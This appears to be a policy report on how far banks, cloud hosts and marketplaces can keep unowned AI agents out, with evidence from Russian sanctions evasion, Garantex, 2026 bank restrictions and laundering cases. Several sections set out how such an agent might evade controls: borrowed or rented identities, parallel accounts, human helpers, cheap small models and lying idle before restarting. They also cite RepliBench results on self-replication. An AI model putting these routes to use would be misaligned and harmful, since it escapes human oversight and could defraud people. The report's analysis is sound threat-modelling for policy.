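An agent whose costs are 75% of its income can bear a 33% rise in costs before it loses money, while one whose costs are 40% of its income can bear a 150% rise. But a premium on one service raises total costs only in proportion to that service's share of them. MaxiDed charged 40% more for servers on which it permitted abuse than for ordinary ones. If servers were a fifth of the agent's costs, that premium would add only 8% to the total.

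### Garantex

Garantex was an exchange where customers traded cryptocurrency and ordinary money. Arete's *US Sanctions Grinex Crypto Exchange* describes it as based in Estonia. The US Treasury sanctioned it in April 2022, which barred Americans from dealing with it, but it continued to operate for almost three more years.

According to Willkie's *DOJ announces the seizure of domains associated with cryptocurrency exchange Garantex* (2025), the US Secret Service seized three of Garantex's domain names in March 2025, and law enforcement froze more than $26 million. The exchange had processed at least $96 billion in transactions since 2019, an average of more than $40 million a day, so the frozen money was less than one average day's business.

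Garantex's employees created a successor called Grinex. TRM Labs, a firm that traces cryptocurrency payments, said the seizure had not stopped the activity. In its account, quoted in The Hacker News' *U.S. Sanctions Garantex and Grinex* (2025), Garantex's leaders quickly carried out a plan they appeared to have had ready for months. Grinex was operating by 14 August, when the Treasury sanctioned it, so the move took at most five months, and probably far less if TRM Labs is right about the plan.

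On the same day, the Treasury renewed its sanctions on Garantex and added three executives and six companies in Russia and Kyrgyzstan, according to Mayer Brown's *Russia/Ukraine Sanctions Update* (2025). Grinex used A7A5, a new stablecoin, or cryptocurrency designed to hold a steady value, in this case that of the rouble. Lourdesamy (2025), in *US Treasury Sanctions Garantex, Successor Grinex, and Executives in Crypto Crackdown*, reports that the Treasury also penalised A7A5's issuer, which had links to Promsvyazbank, a Russian bank already under sanctions.

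A customer of Garantex who moved to Grinex therefore needed no American or European bank. Secondary sanctions can still deter foreign banks and exchanges with American business to protect from dealing with Grinex, but they have little effect on Promsvyazbank, which has already lost its access. As a government cuts off more firms, more of them are free to serve one another. That probably matters more in the long run than how quickly Garantex's staff could set up a new website.

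### Is one willing country enough?

Both sides of the argument over the weakest link can use the Russian evidence. Sceptics can point out that China alone now supplies three quarters of the goods that Western governments most wanted to withhold, that Garantex found successors and partners, and that Russian missiles still contain Western chips. In this view, the outcome depends on the most willing country, and other countries' refusals only change the route the goods take.

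Lefebvre (2026), in *The Cost of EU Export Bans to Russia and Their Circumvention*, argues that the bans apply pressure even though Russia can get round them, because it pays more, waits longer and may get worse goods. Egorov and colleagues found that Russian firms that had relied on the banned imports sold 14% less than comparable firms, and that the gap was as large in 2023 as in 2022. In science and technology it was about 20%. The Russian government did not make up the difference, as the value of public contracts these firms won in a year fell by 31%. Spam, by contrast, returned to its old volume within months of McColo's shutdown.

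The disagreement is largely about what the customer needs. A buyer who needs only a small quantity, and can pay four times the price, needs only one willing seller. A country equipping an army needs millions of parts, so the premium and the delays limit how many it can get. The evidence on Russia's total imports fits the second case better, though Russia may still get the parts for any particular missile.

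Secondary sanctions extended coverage beyond the export bans by reaching banks in countries that had imposed no sanctions of their own. Turkey is the best evidence for this. But Risinger and Hilgenstock point out that the premium on Chinese goods did not rise immediately after the order of December 2023, which counts against the view that the order made the Chinese route much harder. Some of the added cost may have gone to middlemen who arranged payments, and so never appeared in customs records. Chinese banks and exporters may also have found ways to continue at little extra cost.

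### From a state to an unowned agent

Russia is a much stronger customer than any unowned agent. It has a central bank, commercial banks that serve it regardless of US action, and a government that spent the equivalent of 12% to 13% of a year's output supporting the economy between 2022 and 2025. It buys enough that Chinese manufacturers and Turkish traders can build businesses around supplying it. An agent that earns a few hundred dollars a week cannot commission a stablecoin or persuade a friendly government to protect its bank.

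The comparison is less reassuring on scale, because the agent needs to buy far less than Russia does. Russia needs shiploads of physical goods, which pass through customs and leave records that economists in Helsinki and Kyiv can study. The agent needs a server and an account, so a premium that seriously limits an army might be a minor expense for it. One host in a tolerant country could serve thousands of such agents without any goods passing through customs.

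The agent is also harder to put on a list, and secondary sanctions depend on somebody first naming the customer whom outsiders must avoid. The United States could publish the names of Russian banks and arms makers, but an unowned agent may have no stable name, or may use a person's. According to Mondaq, most secondary sanctions also require that the outsider knew what it was doing and that the transaction was significant. Renting a $25 server to an apparently ordinary customer would meet neither condition. A government could instead punish hosts that do not check who their customers are, but it would then need other governments to accept that a duty to check was reasonable.

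A government would also need a strong motive to threaten third parties. The United States threatened the banks of friendly countries over a major war, and even then it exempted energy. An unowned agent that commits fraud in several countries might provoke a similar threat, but one that translates manuals almost certainly would not. If a government did issue such a threat, the fall in trade that nobody had banned suggests that hosts would turn away many lawful customers who looked like agents, as a precaution.

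## How banks, cloud providers and marketplaces treat AI agents in 2026

Several of the largest American banks began turning away AI agents in October 2026 without being threatened, whereas the United States had to threaten foreign banks before they would turn away Russian customers. The American banks were reacting largely to Muse, a personal assistant that Meta launched in September, and to the prospect of customers giving it their bank passwords and asking it to manage their money. Agents of this kind have owners, so the banks' decisions are only indirect evidence about unowned agents. But the decisions show how well large firms can recognise software and keep it out.

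### What the American banks restricted

On 13 October, JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said the bank would not let outside agents log in to customers' accounts or act in them (Hong, 2026, *'You don't want rogue agents'*, Fortune). Bank of America described its own limits the next day, and Citigroup and the brokerage Charles Schwab followed on 16 October. Axios reported on 22 October that Morgan Stanley had begun to block agents too (Mills, 2026, *Scoop*). The policies differ (National Law Review, 2026, *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents*; The Paypers, 2026, *Citi and BofA restrict AI agent access to accounts*).

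| Firm | Policy on outside agents | What it permits or plans |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | Blocks them from logging in or acting | Read-only data through services such as Plaid |
| Citigroup | Blocks logins and transactions | Read-only data through certain services |
| Bank of America | Limits access until it settles who is liable for payments | Wants a person to approve money leaving an account |
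| Morgan Stanley | Blocks them from its platforms | No published alternative |
| Charles Schwab | Blocks unauthorised agents | Is building connections that let agents read but not move money |
| Wells Fargo | Lets customers use them at their own risk | May limit or end an agent's access at any time |

With read-only access, the customer tells the bank to share data with an outside service, which can see balances and transactions but cannot pay anyone. The assistant in Gorelov's example could still notice when the consumer's account held more than $2,000, but at JPMorgan it could no longer move the excess into savings.

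Wells Fargo's terms, effective from 24 November, allow AI agents. They treat every transaction an agent starts as one the customer authorised, and the bank disclaims any duty to monitor what agents do. According to TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers*, Citigroup, PNC and Citizens also changed their terms in November to make customers responsible for agents they let in, even if somebody hacks the agent. JPMorgan has banned agents and similarly shifted liability to customers. More's *JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America warn customers they could be liable* dates JPMorgan's new agreement to 27 October, while National Law Review gives 1 January 2027.

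The United States has more than 4,000 banks, so a handful of refusals covers only a small fraction of them, though the banks that refused hold a large share of the country's deposits. A customer who wants an agent to move money can open an account elsewhere. The brokerage Robinhood already offers accounts for agents, with separate funds, spending limits and a switch that stops the agent, according to American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*. Robinhood puts the risk on the customer.

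### Why the banks refused

The banks most often cited security. An agent with a customer's password has all of the customer's permissions, leaves no separate record, and gets past the extra login checks that banks added to stop impostors. Fraudsters could also feed the agent false instructions. Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts* found no confirmed case of a customer losing money in the activity that Axios and Reuters reported, so the banks were acting mostly on what might happen.

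The banks also had money at stake. The average American current account pays about 0.1% interest, and an assistant could automatically move idle cash into accounts that pay between 3.3% and 5%. The Paypers cites an estimate by the chief economist of Apollo, an investment firm, that JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest, and that paying 3% on them would cost the three banks about $47 billion a year, close to half of their combined earnings.

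Large banks therefore profit from refusing agents, whether or not they are concerned about safety. Profit is a more durable motive than the public anger that led firms to drop Kiwi Farms, so the restrictions on moving money may well last. But a small bank with few idle deposits has the opposite incentive, because it loses little if agents chase higher rates and could win customers who are unhappy with the large banks' restrictions.

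None of this applies to an unowned agent that wants an account to receive its pay. The account would not threaten JPMorgan's deposits, so the bank's only reasons to refuse it would be the usual ones, identity rules and fraud risk.

Regulators could reinforce the restrictions or loosen them. They have privately welcomed them, according to The Paypers, but an American rule from October 2024 would require banks to share data with third parties whom a customer authorises. A federal court blocked its enforcement, and the compliance date for the largest banks, 1 April 2026, passed without effect. In August 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau sent a revised proposal to the White House for review. The bureau has to decide who counts as a customer's authorised representative and whether banks may charge for access. If agents qualify, banks might have to let them read account data, but the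 rule would not require banks to let them make payments.

### Telling an agent from its customer

A policy of refusing agents only works if the bank can recognise them, and banks give conflicting accounts of whether they can. According to Mills, many cannot tell whether the customer asked for an agent's activity. One bank executive said it was hard to tell an agent the customer had authorised from one that had gone rogue and got into the account. Some agents had phoned call centres or appeared to act without instructions. A June article in the trade magazine Digital Transactions (2026) said more broadly that banks "cannot reliably distinguish" human customers from agents acting for them.

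Banks typically flag and block transactions by agents that use a customer's login, a banking industry source said in Dunya News' *US banks are blocking third-party AI agents access to customer accounts* (2026). Schwab's chief executive said he receives a daily report on blocked agents and that the number is small. National Law Review puts the number at 10 to 20 attempts a week to move clients' money. Morgan Stanley says it has seen no rogue agents on its platforms.

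These accounts could all be accurate, because a bank can count only the agents it catches. An assistant run by a well-known company is probably among the easier ones to catch, since its requests don't come from the customer's own device. Schwab's count might be small because few clients use agents, as its chief executive believes, or because Schwab fails to detect the others.

Even a good detector can flag far more people than agents when agents are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that one login in 1,000 comes from an agent, and that a detector catches 90% of agents while wrongly flagging 1% of people. Out of 100,000 logins, it would flag 90 agents and 999 people. A bank that blocked every flagged login would lock out about 11 ordinary customers for each agent it stopped. This may be why several banks rewrote their liability terms as well as, or instead of, blocking agents, since a bank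 can hold a customer responsible for an agent without detecting it.

Meta is developing a protocol called Poppy, which would signal to a firm that it is dealing with somebody's personal agent. That would help banks with agents whose makers want to cooperate, but an agent posing as a person will not send the signal.

An unowned agent with an account under a borrowed name would be harder to detect than Muse. A bank notices Muse partly because a customer who has logged in from the same phone for years suddenly appears to be somewhere else. An agent that had used the account from the day it opened would show no such change, so the bank would have to rely on the agent's behavior or on the original identity check.

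### Meow and the person who signs

While large banks were shutting out agents, the fintech company Meow was advertising to them. Crawford (2026) told customers in the launch post, *AI Agents Can Now Open and Run Your Business Bank Account*, that an assistant such as Claude or ChatGPT could apply for an account, complete KYC, issue cards and send payments. Seven weeks later, Arvanaghi (2026) announced in *AI Agents Can Now Form Your Company* that an agent could also form a company in the same conversation. Each agent could run its own limited liability company, with its own account and card. Sharman had to approach dozens of providers to get a company and an account, whereas Meow offers both in response to a single prompt.

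An agent that can "complete KYC" still seems to need a human for part of the identity check. In Archetype's *Meow Lets AI Agents Open and Run Bank Accounts* (2026), an employee of a venture capital fund describes giving an agent one instruction and watching it do everything in the application until it reached the verification documents, which a human had to sign off. Meow's own wording is more careful in *Why Every Bank Account Will Be Opened by an AI Agent*, where the agent can "help you complete" the checks on the person and the business.

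Meow, which is not a bank, offers accounts through Grasshopper Bank, a federally insured American bank that has to make the usual checks on a company and whoever controls it. So each account apparently still has a verified person behind it, and an agent without one should fail those checks as it would anywhere else. According to The Next Web's *Meow Technologies launches the first agentic banking platform for AI agents*, agents also cannot move money on their own by default, though an owner can presumably change this.

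On this evidence, Meow is lenient towards agents with owners, which is lawful, but not towards agents without them. There seems to be no published test like Sharman's of how strict Meow's checks are in practice.

The greater risk comes after the account opens, because the check establishes only who was behind the account on the first day. If that person later dies or loses interest, the company still exists, the card still works and the agent still has its instructions. Hu and Fangting describe blockchain agents that become unowned in this way, and the same could happen to an agent with a company and an ordinary bank account. The account's papers would be genuine, so the bank would find out only if it contacted the owner or something else went wrong.

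Ordinary businesses are also starting to use agents in their accounts, which makes it harder for a bank to identify an abandoned agent by its machine-like behaviour. The payments company Stripe has opened its business accounts to agents, according to The Paypers' *Stripe launches Treasury for AI agents* (2026). The business decides what its agent can see, whether it can act, and which payments need human approval. Kubrio, a children's education platform whose founder is its only employee, has an agent that checks balances, failed payments and refunds every morning. The founder plans to let it transfer money and pay contractors, with his approval for each payment.

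### Should cloud providers check their customers?

The best-known proposal to require cloud providers to check identities, as banks must, concerns much larger customers than the translating agent.

In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Lennart Heim and colleagues argue that companies renting out computing power could help regulators by securing the systems on their machines, keeping records about customers, verifying what customers are doing, and cutting off those who break the rules. According to the paper, a provider could verify a customer's activity without reading the customer's data. It already knows which machines the customer rents and for how long, and from information like this it could estimate the total computing power used and whether the customer was training a large model or running a finished one.

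This scheme would work best on customers who rent thousands of specialised chips for months. Like other schemes aimed at large AI developers, it would miss an agent that rents one ordinary server. Heim and colleagues also accept that international adoption is key to the scheme, which is a milder form of the weakest-link objection.

The United States came close to introducing checks in January 2024, when the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers verify the identity of foreign customers and make their foreign resellers do the same. Providers would have collected names, addresses, payment details and IP addresses, and reported foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The proposal covered only foreigners, but providers would have had to ask every customer for enough information to tell who was foreign.

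The department had not finalised the rule when President Biden left office in January 2025. On his first day back, President Trump revoked Biden's order on AI, which was the basis for the reports on model training. The identity checks rested on a separate order that Trump had signed in January 2021, so his administration could still have revived that half of the proposal.

Some other countries already impose a duty:

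- India's cybersecurity agency told data centres, cloud providers and sellers of virtual servers in 2022 to record customers' validated names and contact details, along with their reasons for buying. They have to keep the records for at least five years.
- Russia has required hosting companies to identify their customers since December 2023, and to join a state register.
- China's Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, obliges firms to obtain real identities before they provide network access or register domain names.

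The European Union requires registrars to verify the contact details of people who register domain names, but it places no comparable general duty on hosts.

India's rule also covered VPN companies, which route customers' traffic through their own servers to hide where it comes from. Several responded by removing their servers from India in 2022 and continued to serve Indian customers from abroad. An agent can move just as easily, since most of its clients won't know or care which country its server is in.

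No one has measured how many hosts in practice refuse customers without a verifiable identity. The large cloud providers usually ask for a payment card and a phone number, and they give new accounts low limits on specialised chips. They do this mainly to avoid unpaid bills, but it also discourages casual abuse. However, MaxiDed's merchants had little trouble renting from ordinary hosts, so the share of hosts that refuse such customers is probably not high.

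### Is computing power easy to deny?

People who study this disagree partly because they have different kinds of agent in mind. An agent needs a computer to run its program, and an ordinary server for a few dollars a month is enough. It also needs a model to make its decisions. If it runs its own copy of an open-weight model, which anyone can download, no AI company can cut it off, but it has to rent specialised chips with enough memory to hold the model.

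The cost of running an agent depends heavily on the size of its model. A model with 500 billion parameters (weights), stored at one byte each, needs about 500 gigabytes of memory, or seven chips with 80 gigabytes each. At an assumed $2.50 an hour per chip, the agent would pay about $12,600 a month. A model with 20 billion parameters fits on one modest graphics card, which costs about $216 a month at 30 cents an hour. The blog-writing agent that reportedly earned $200 in a week could afford the small model if it kept that income up, but not the large one.

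Those who think it is easy to deny agents computing power point out that large models need expensive chips, which comparatively few firms rent out in quantity. Those firms ask for a name and a reliable means of payment, and they can shut down an account within minutes. A customer who spends $12,600 a month also gets more attention than one who spends $216, though perhaps only from sales staff. An agent with such a large monthly bill needs a steady income, so anyone who interrupts that income also threatens its access to computing power.

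The opposing view is based on agents that run on small models. Such an agent needs only one host out of thousands, it can go through a reseller, and some providers take cryptocurrency, as Qu and colleagues report. Developers keep producing small models that match the large ones of a year or two earlier, so the cost of running a useful agent falls even if chips don't get cheaper. An agent might also avoid paying by breaking into other people's computers. Criminals have run botnets that way for decades, and in July 2026 agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a well-run company.

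METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, said in a 2024 post on rogue replication that it saw no decisive barrier to agents obtaining computing power on a large scale. RepliBench, published by the UK's AI Security Institute in April 2025, tests the skills an AI system would need to copy itself and keep running. The models it tested could set up servers at cloud providers, but they struggled to pass KYC checks and to keep copies of themselves running reliably. This supports the view that identity checks help keep agents out. But those models date from early 2025 and their successors are far more capable, so the results are better evidence of which steps are hardest than of whether current models would still fail them.

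If Qu and colleagues are right that agents still struggle to earn enough to cover their costs, a refusal by a host matters less than a refusal by whoever pays the agent.

Gatekeepers can probably make it hard for an unowned agent to get large amounts of computing power, but not small amounts. A small model can translate a product description. It is much less certain that one could run a fraud across several countries or avoid investigators for a year, though this may change with each generation of models.

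### Marketplaces: agents that buy and agents that sell

Marketplaces took a similar line to the banks, in some cases earlier. National Law Review reports that Amazon has used technical measures to block Muse and sent legal demands to the AI company Perplexity over its browser agent, Comet, and that the airline Delta and the review site Yelp have also shut agents out. These measures target agents that browse or buy for a customer. Marketplaces that earn money from advertising have good reason to object to such agents, because they don't look at the ads.

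eBay changed its user agreement with effect from February 2026 to forbid agents that place orders without human review, unless eBay has given permission. Amazon's agreement with its sellers takes a softer line on the software that sellers use to run their shops. Since March 2026 it has required agents to identify themselves as automated and to stop if Amazon tells them to. A seller may therefore use an agent, but there still has to be a seller.

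The translating agent would be that seller, so the rules on who may open an account matter more to it than the rules on shopping bots. Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, larger platforms on which businesses sell to consumers must collect each trader's name, address, payment account details and a copy of an identity document or its electronic equivalent. An American law in force since 2023 requires marketplaces to verify sellers who make at least 200 sales and $5,000 in a year, but it covers only new physical goods, not translations. Upwork, a large marketplace for freelance work, can ask a freelancer for an official document and a live check that the person matches it.

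Nearly all the large marketplaces probably keep out an agent that admits it has no owner, because their application forms require the name of a person or firm. Almost nothing is known about how well they keep out an agent that uses somebody else's name. People rent out and sell accounts on freelance sites, although the sites forbid it, and an agent could presumably rent or buy one. The agent's work might even attract less suspicion than a human impostor's, since many freelancers now use AI openly and a buyer who receives a good translation has no reason to complain.

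### How agents differ from human evaders

The evidence on spam, tax havens and sanctions is about people, and only some of the ways an AI agent differs from people help it.

An agent can search for a lenient counterparty with far less effort than a person can, and services such as Meow now let it fill in most of the forms, so banks, hosts and marketplaces can no longer count on tedious applications to put applicants off.

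An agent can also run many accounts at once. If a marketplace has a 50% chance of closing any given account in a month, and finds each account independently, a seller with five accounts has about a 3% chance of losing them all that month. But detection would rarely be independent, because one agent would write all the messages, use similar machines and send the income to the same place. A marketplace that recognised one account could look for the others.

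Each account also needs an identity that passes the check. An agent can copy itself at almost no cost, but doing so doesn't give it more valid passports. It could use forged or stolen documents, or recruit people to lend their names, but both get harder as the number of accounts grows. Where gatekeepers actually verify identities, the supply of usable identities limits the agent more than the supply of accounts does.

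The police shut down vDOS by arresting the people who ran it, but they could not close an unowned agent's business that way, and the threat of arrest does not deter the agent. Unlike a human criminal with rent to pay, an agent with a stored copy could also stay idle for a year at almost no cost and start again when somebody paid for a server.

A bank that closes a customer's account by mistake risks a lawsuit or a complaint to a regulator. A gatekeeper that wrongly refuses an unowned agent runs neither risk, because the agent can't sue or complain and nobody will do so for it.

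Gatekeepers probably have the most influence over agents' human helpers. As of late 2026, an agent that wants a bank account needs a person to pass the identity check, and that person becomes the account's legal holder. They can empty the account, and the agent cannot take them to court. The helper can also go to prison if the agent commits fraud. Helpers will therefore want payment for the risk, and the agent will have to choose them carefully or lose money to some of them.

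Criminals already solve this problem by recruiting money mules, people who are often young or short of money, to receive and pass on funds through their own accounts. Banks have long experience of looking for them. An agent could recruit in the same way and more persistently, but it would face the same bank controls, and the police could find and question every helper. An agent that depends on a helper is also harder to call unowned, since the law would hold the helper answerable for the account whatever the two had agreed.

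## How much coverage is enough, and what it costs

A government could ask gatekeepers to pursue one of three goals against unowned agents: deny them any account or server, limit how much money or computing power they can get, or cut them off soon after they get in. Only the first goal needs near-universal coverage, because it is the only one that fails if a single gatekeeper accepts an agent.

The weakest-link objection assumes that the goal is to keep autonomous agents out of every firm. That is nearly impossible in a layer with thousands of firms, since a persistent agent can try them all. Nobody has managed it with criminals' money either. The criminologist Levi (2020), in *Evaluating the Control of Money Laundering and Its Underlying Offences*, calls total elimination too severe a test of policy and thinks highly effective controls would probably cause intolerable collateral damage.

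Limiting scale is a more modest goal, which the sanctions on Russia partly met. Partial coverage helps here, because each firm that refuses makes a replacement slower to find or more expensive. A firm that accepted an agent by mistake can cut its access short by noticing sooner and closing the account, even if no other firm refuses the agent.

### What faster closure achieves

Suppose that an unowned agent runs an online fraud and receives the victims' money in a bank account under a borrowed name. The account passes $v$ dollars a day. As in the calculation for the spam sellers, $L$ is how long an account lasts and $d$ is how long a replacement takes, here in days. The yearly flow is

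$$F = 365\,v\,\frac{L}{L+d}.$$

The inputs here are invented. If the account moves $5,000 a day, stays open for 10 days and takes 20 days to replace, the agent moves about $608,000 a year. If the bank closes the account after 2 days instead, that falls 73% to about $166,000, even though no more banks refuse the agent.

Banks could get the same result by refusing more often, but the increase would have to be large. Only the ratio of $L$ to $d$ matters, so cutting the account's life to a fifth has the same effect as making a replacement take five times as long, or 100 days. If search time is inversely proportional to the number of willing banks, four in five of the banks that would have accepted the agent would have to start refusing it, raising coverage from 90% to 98%, for example. That might involve hundreds of banks, some with no interest in helping, whereas any bank can close accounts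 faster on its own.

However, quick closure works only at careless banks, which want the agent gone once they notice it. A bank that is lenient on purpose will keep the account open as long as it is profitable. Someone else then has to get the account closed, as brand owners and card networks did with the spam sellers' accounts.

### Several accounts at once

An agent can undo the effect of quick closure by keeping several accounts, or by replacing them faster.

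| Invented case | Accounts sought in parallel | Days open | Days to replace | Yearly flow | Accounts used a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 10 | 20 | $608,000 | 12 |
| Faster closure | 1 | 2 | 20 | $166,000 | 17 |
| Slower replacement | 1 | 10 | 100 | $166,000 | 3 |
| Faster closure, parallel accounts | 4 | 2 | 20 | $664,000 | 66 |
| Faster closure, next-day replacement | 1 | 2 | 1 | $1,217,000 | 122 |

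With four accounts, the agent moves more money than it did at the start, but it uses up 66 accounts a year instead of 12, and each one needs a name that passes the bank's checks. Each account moves only $10,000 before it closes, down from $50,000, so the price of an account starts to matter.

*How Foreign Scammers Use U.S. Banks to Fleece Americans*, Brewminate's reprint of a June 2025 ProPublica report, gives some evidence on that price. In one scheme, middlemen paid Bank of America employees bribes of $200 to $250 per account. At $250, an account that carries $10,000 costs its user 2.5% of the flow, which is hardly a deterrent. But a laundering group also recruited a man near Los Angeles to set up companies and bank accounts for $70,000. He ended up with seven accounts, which works out to $10,000 per account. At that price, a two-day account in the example would earn nothing.

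The same man's case shows how short the replacement time can be. Bank of America restricted one of his accounts on 19 October 2022 because it suspected fraud. The next day he had another account there in the name of his second company, and by 1 November he had four more at three other banks. Investigators found that he had given largely the same details for both companies, apart from the address and email. When replacement takes a day, closing an account after two days leaves the agent better off than in the starting case. Bank of America restricted the account quickly enough but failed to connect the next application to the same person.

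There can also be many parallel accounts. *How Pig Butchering Scams Use Shell Companies To Launder Money*, by the business-verification firm Middesk, describes a New York case. The Queens District Attorney charged a woman with stealing at least $2 million from 17 victims, after over $5 million had moved through 97 bank accounts belonging to shell companies registered at her apartment. That is about $52,000 an account, close to the $50,000 in the invented starting case. Middesk has an interest in the story because it sells checks that would flag such an address, but a bank that compared addresses would almost certainly have noticed that the companies shared one.

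In cryptocurrency the replacement time is close to zero, because anybody can create a new wallet in seconds. *Towards Understanding Crypto Money Laundering in Web3* (2023) compared laundering accounts on Ethereum with a random sample of ordinary ones. Many of the laundering accounts were "used-and-dumped" after an extremely short life. Others sat idle, and one hacker who stole assets in 2018 didn't move them until 2020. Shortening the life of a wallet would achieve nothing, so control has to come when somebody exchanges the coins for ordinary money.

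### Harms that need little money

Limiting the flow of money, even successfully, does not prevent harms that are cheap to cause. By the earlier estimate, an agent can run a small model for about $216 a month. The $10,000 that passes through one account that lasts two days would cover almost four years of that, if the agent moved the money elsewhere before the bank closed the account. An agent that harasses somebody or spreads forged documents needs a server and a lot of time, but not a large income.

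The limit does constrain an agent that needs scale. A rented 500-billion-parameter model costs about $151,000 a year at the prices assumed earlier, which would take nearly all of a $166,000 flow. A flow of $608,000 would pay for four. So faster closure could keep a fraudulent agent from expanding, though the agent could still exist.

American officials faced the same difference after the attacks of September 2001. Money-laundering rules had been designed to find criminals' gains, and Congress now wanted them to find money on its way to terrorists. Judge and Kashyap (2024), in *Anti-Money Laundering*, a review for the Wharton School, call this "a very different type of aim". Criminal gains tend to be large and arrive after the crime. The money for an attack may be a small, lawfully obtained sum, and before the attack it looks like ordinary spending.

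### Scam money at large banks

On paper, almost every American bank refuses customers who will not identify themselves, because the law requires each bank to have a programme of customer checks.

In March 2023 somebody applied online for a Chase account in the name of Middlesex Truck and Coach, a Boston truck repair firm. The firm's co-owner says a branch manager told him that Chase had asked for a digital signature and the firm's tax number, but no personal identification. Scammers used the account to collect hundreds of thousands of dollars from people they had befriended online and talked into fake investments. The owners learned of the account when a victim sued them.

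This is the most relevant case in ProPublica's report for an unowned agent, because the account apparently had no identified person behind it. Elsewhere, employees overrode the controls. Federal prosecutors said bribed staff opened 754 accounts at Bank of America under 13 false addresses and listed 176 of the customers at one small home.

The victim who sued Middlesex had tried to wire money to scammers 11 times, and a bank stopped him once, when PNC's fraud department phoned him. He then opened an account at Wells Fargo and sent $150,000 from there. The weakest-link problem therefore also exists on the victim's side, where one careful bank can protect a customer only until the customer goes to another. According to OCCRP, a network of investigative journalists, leaked call-centre files show scammers steering victims towards particular digital banks, apparently because those banks asked fewer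 questions.

Banks have little incentive to close the gap between policy and practice. The regulations do not require a bank's programme to be effective, ProPublica notes, and more scrutiny at the start slows business. A lawyer who is suing the brokerage Charles Schwab told CBS News that card issuers are good at stopping fraud because they are "on the hook" for it, while banks mostly are not liable when a customer wires money to a criminal. Her lawsuit gives her a stake in this argument, but the spam research supports her point about incentives. The American Bankers Association replied that customers open more than 140 million accounts a year and that criminals sometimes get through. It wants telecommunications firms and social media platforms to do more.

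Both sides could be right, because banks that wrongly accepted only one application in 10,000 would still open 14,000 bad accounts a year. Investigative reporting collects failures, so it cannot show how common they are. It does show that treating a big bank as always refusing or always accepting is a mistake. Chase turns away most people who have no identification, but it accepted at least one. If an agent can apply repeatedly, its chance of getting an account depends on how often the checks fail.

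Findley, Nielson and Sharman's *Banking bad* (2024) gives more systematic evidence from a field experiment, in which they followed up their research on anonymous companies by asking banks for accounts. They set up 12 shell companies, some in tax havens such as the Seychelles and others in countries with a high risk of corruption, such as Papua New Guinea (ICIJ, *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions*, 2021). In an earlier summary, Nielson (2021) called the banks "remarkably insensitive to risk in opening accounts", which contradicted both the rules and what scholars had told the researchers to expect. The researchers attribute the banks' behaviour to routine, since staff follow the same script whoever is asking.

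Other governments have begun to change banks' incentives. Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse scam victims up to £85,000 a claim, even if the customer authorised the payment. Australia has passed a law that will require banks to tell one another about suspect accounts. In the United States this sharing is voluntary, and a former Secret Service investigator told ProPublica that banks are not doing it.

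### Honest customers and poor countries

If banks cannot tell risky customers from safe ones, stricter banks will refuse more of both. The downsides of high coverage therefore depend heavily on how well gatekeepers can tell the two groups apart.

Money mules' accounts are hard to pick out. *Money-Mule Detection as a Relational Learning Problem* (Ahmad and Deodhar, 2026) uses five years of Indian retail banking records covering 400 million transactions. Of 94,063 labelled accounts, about 2,450 (2.6%) were confirmed mule accounts. Each of their transfers looks ordinary, but the signs lie in whom the account deals with and how its activity changes over time. Most banks still rely on fixed rules that check neither. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes the trade-off in these rules, where raising few alerts lets skilled criminals through and raising many gives analysts too many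 false ones to handle.

A bank that decides after two days has seen less of an account than one that decides after ten, so it is harder to judge which accounts to close. Suppose the slower decision wrongly closes 0.1% of new accounts and the faster one 1%. With 140 million new accounts a year, wrongful closures would rise from 140,000 to 1.4 million.

Some banks avoid having to tell honest clients from risky ones by leaving whole markets, a practice called de-risking. Checking a client bank in a small country takes about as much work as checking one in a large country. If the checks cost $100,000 a year and the small client earns the correspondent bank $60,000, the correspondent drops it, even if the client is honest. World Bank (2018) research describes de-risking as ultimately a business decision. It adds that correspondent accounts support trade, the money migrants send home and payments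 for humanitarian work.

The damage is hard to measure. The World Bank's *De-risking in the Financial Sector* reports on two 2015 surveys, one about companies that handle migrants' remittances and one about correspondent banking. Both found closures in pockets around the world, some much worse affected than others. The Center for Global Development, a think tank, warns that few banks and remittance companies answered the first survey. Companies that had lost their accounts may have been more likely to reply, which would exaggerate the problem.

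According to the Charity & Security Network, which represents non-profit groups, the World Bank's later case studies found a limited effect on whole economies but often an intense one on particular banks. That fits a pattern in which most countries keep enough correspondents and a few customers lose all of theirs. National totals barely change when a remittance company without a bank account has to close or carry cash, or when a charity that cannot wire money to a war zone has to find another way to pay its staff.

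The best evidence on trade is the research Borchert and colleagues describe in IPP Media's *The impact of de-risking by correspondent banks on international trade*. Correspondent banking between pairs of countries was stable until 2014 and then grew steadily more concentrated as banks withdrew. Firms whose local bank lost its correspondents exported less, and extra sales at home made up only part of the loss.

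The World Bank notes that de-risking can also reduce coverage by pushing customers into unregulated channels. Judge and Kashyap describe a similar pattern in the United States. When Congress tightened the rules on banks, money launderers looked for routes outside the banks, so in 1994 Congress extended more of the rules to money-transfer firms. Supervision of those firms is still much weaker than supervision of banks.

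### What the money buys

The policy researcher Ronald Pol made the best-known criticism of this system's value in *Anti-money laundering* (2020). He estimated that the rules have less than a 0.1% impact on criminal finances and that compliance costs more than a hundred times what the authorities recover. *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, quotes the underlying figures. Criminals generate about $3 trillion a year, the authorities intercept about $3 billion, and banks and other businesses spend more than $300 billion on compliance.

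Pol calls the data poorly validated and says the findings cannot be definitive. Estimates of the cost alone vary widely. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that also wants to cut the rules back, once put the American share at $4.8 billion to $8 billion a year. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so Pol's total would suggest a share nearer $75 billion.

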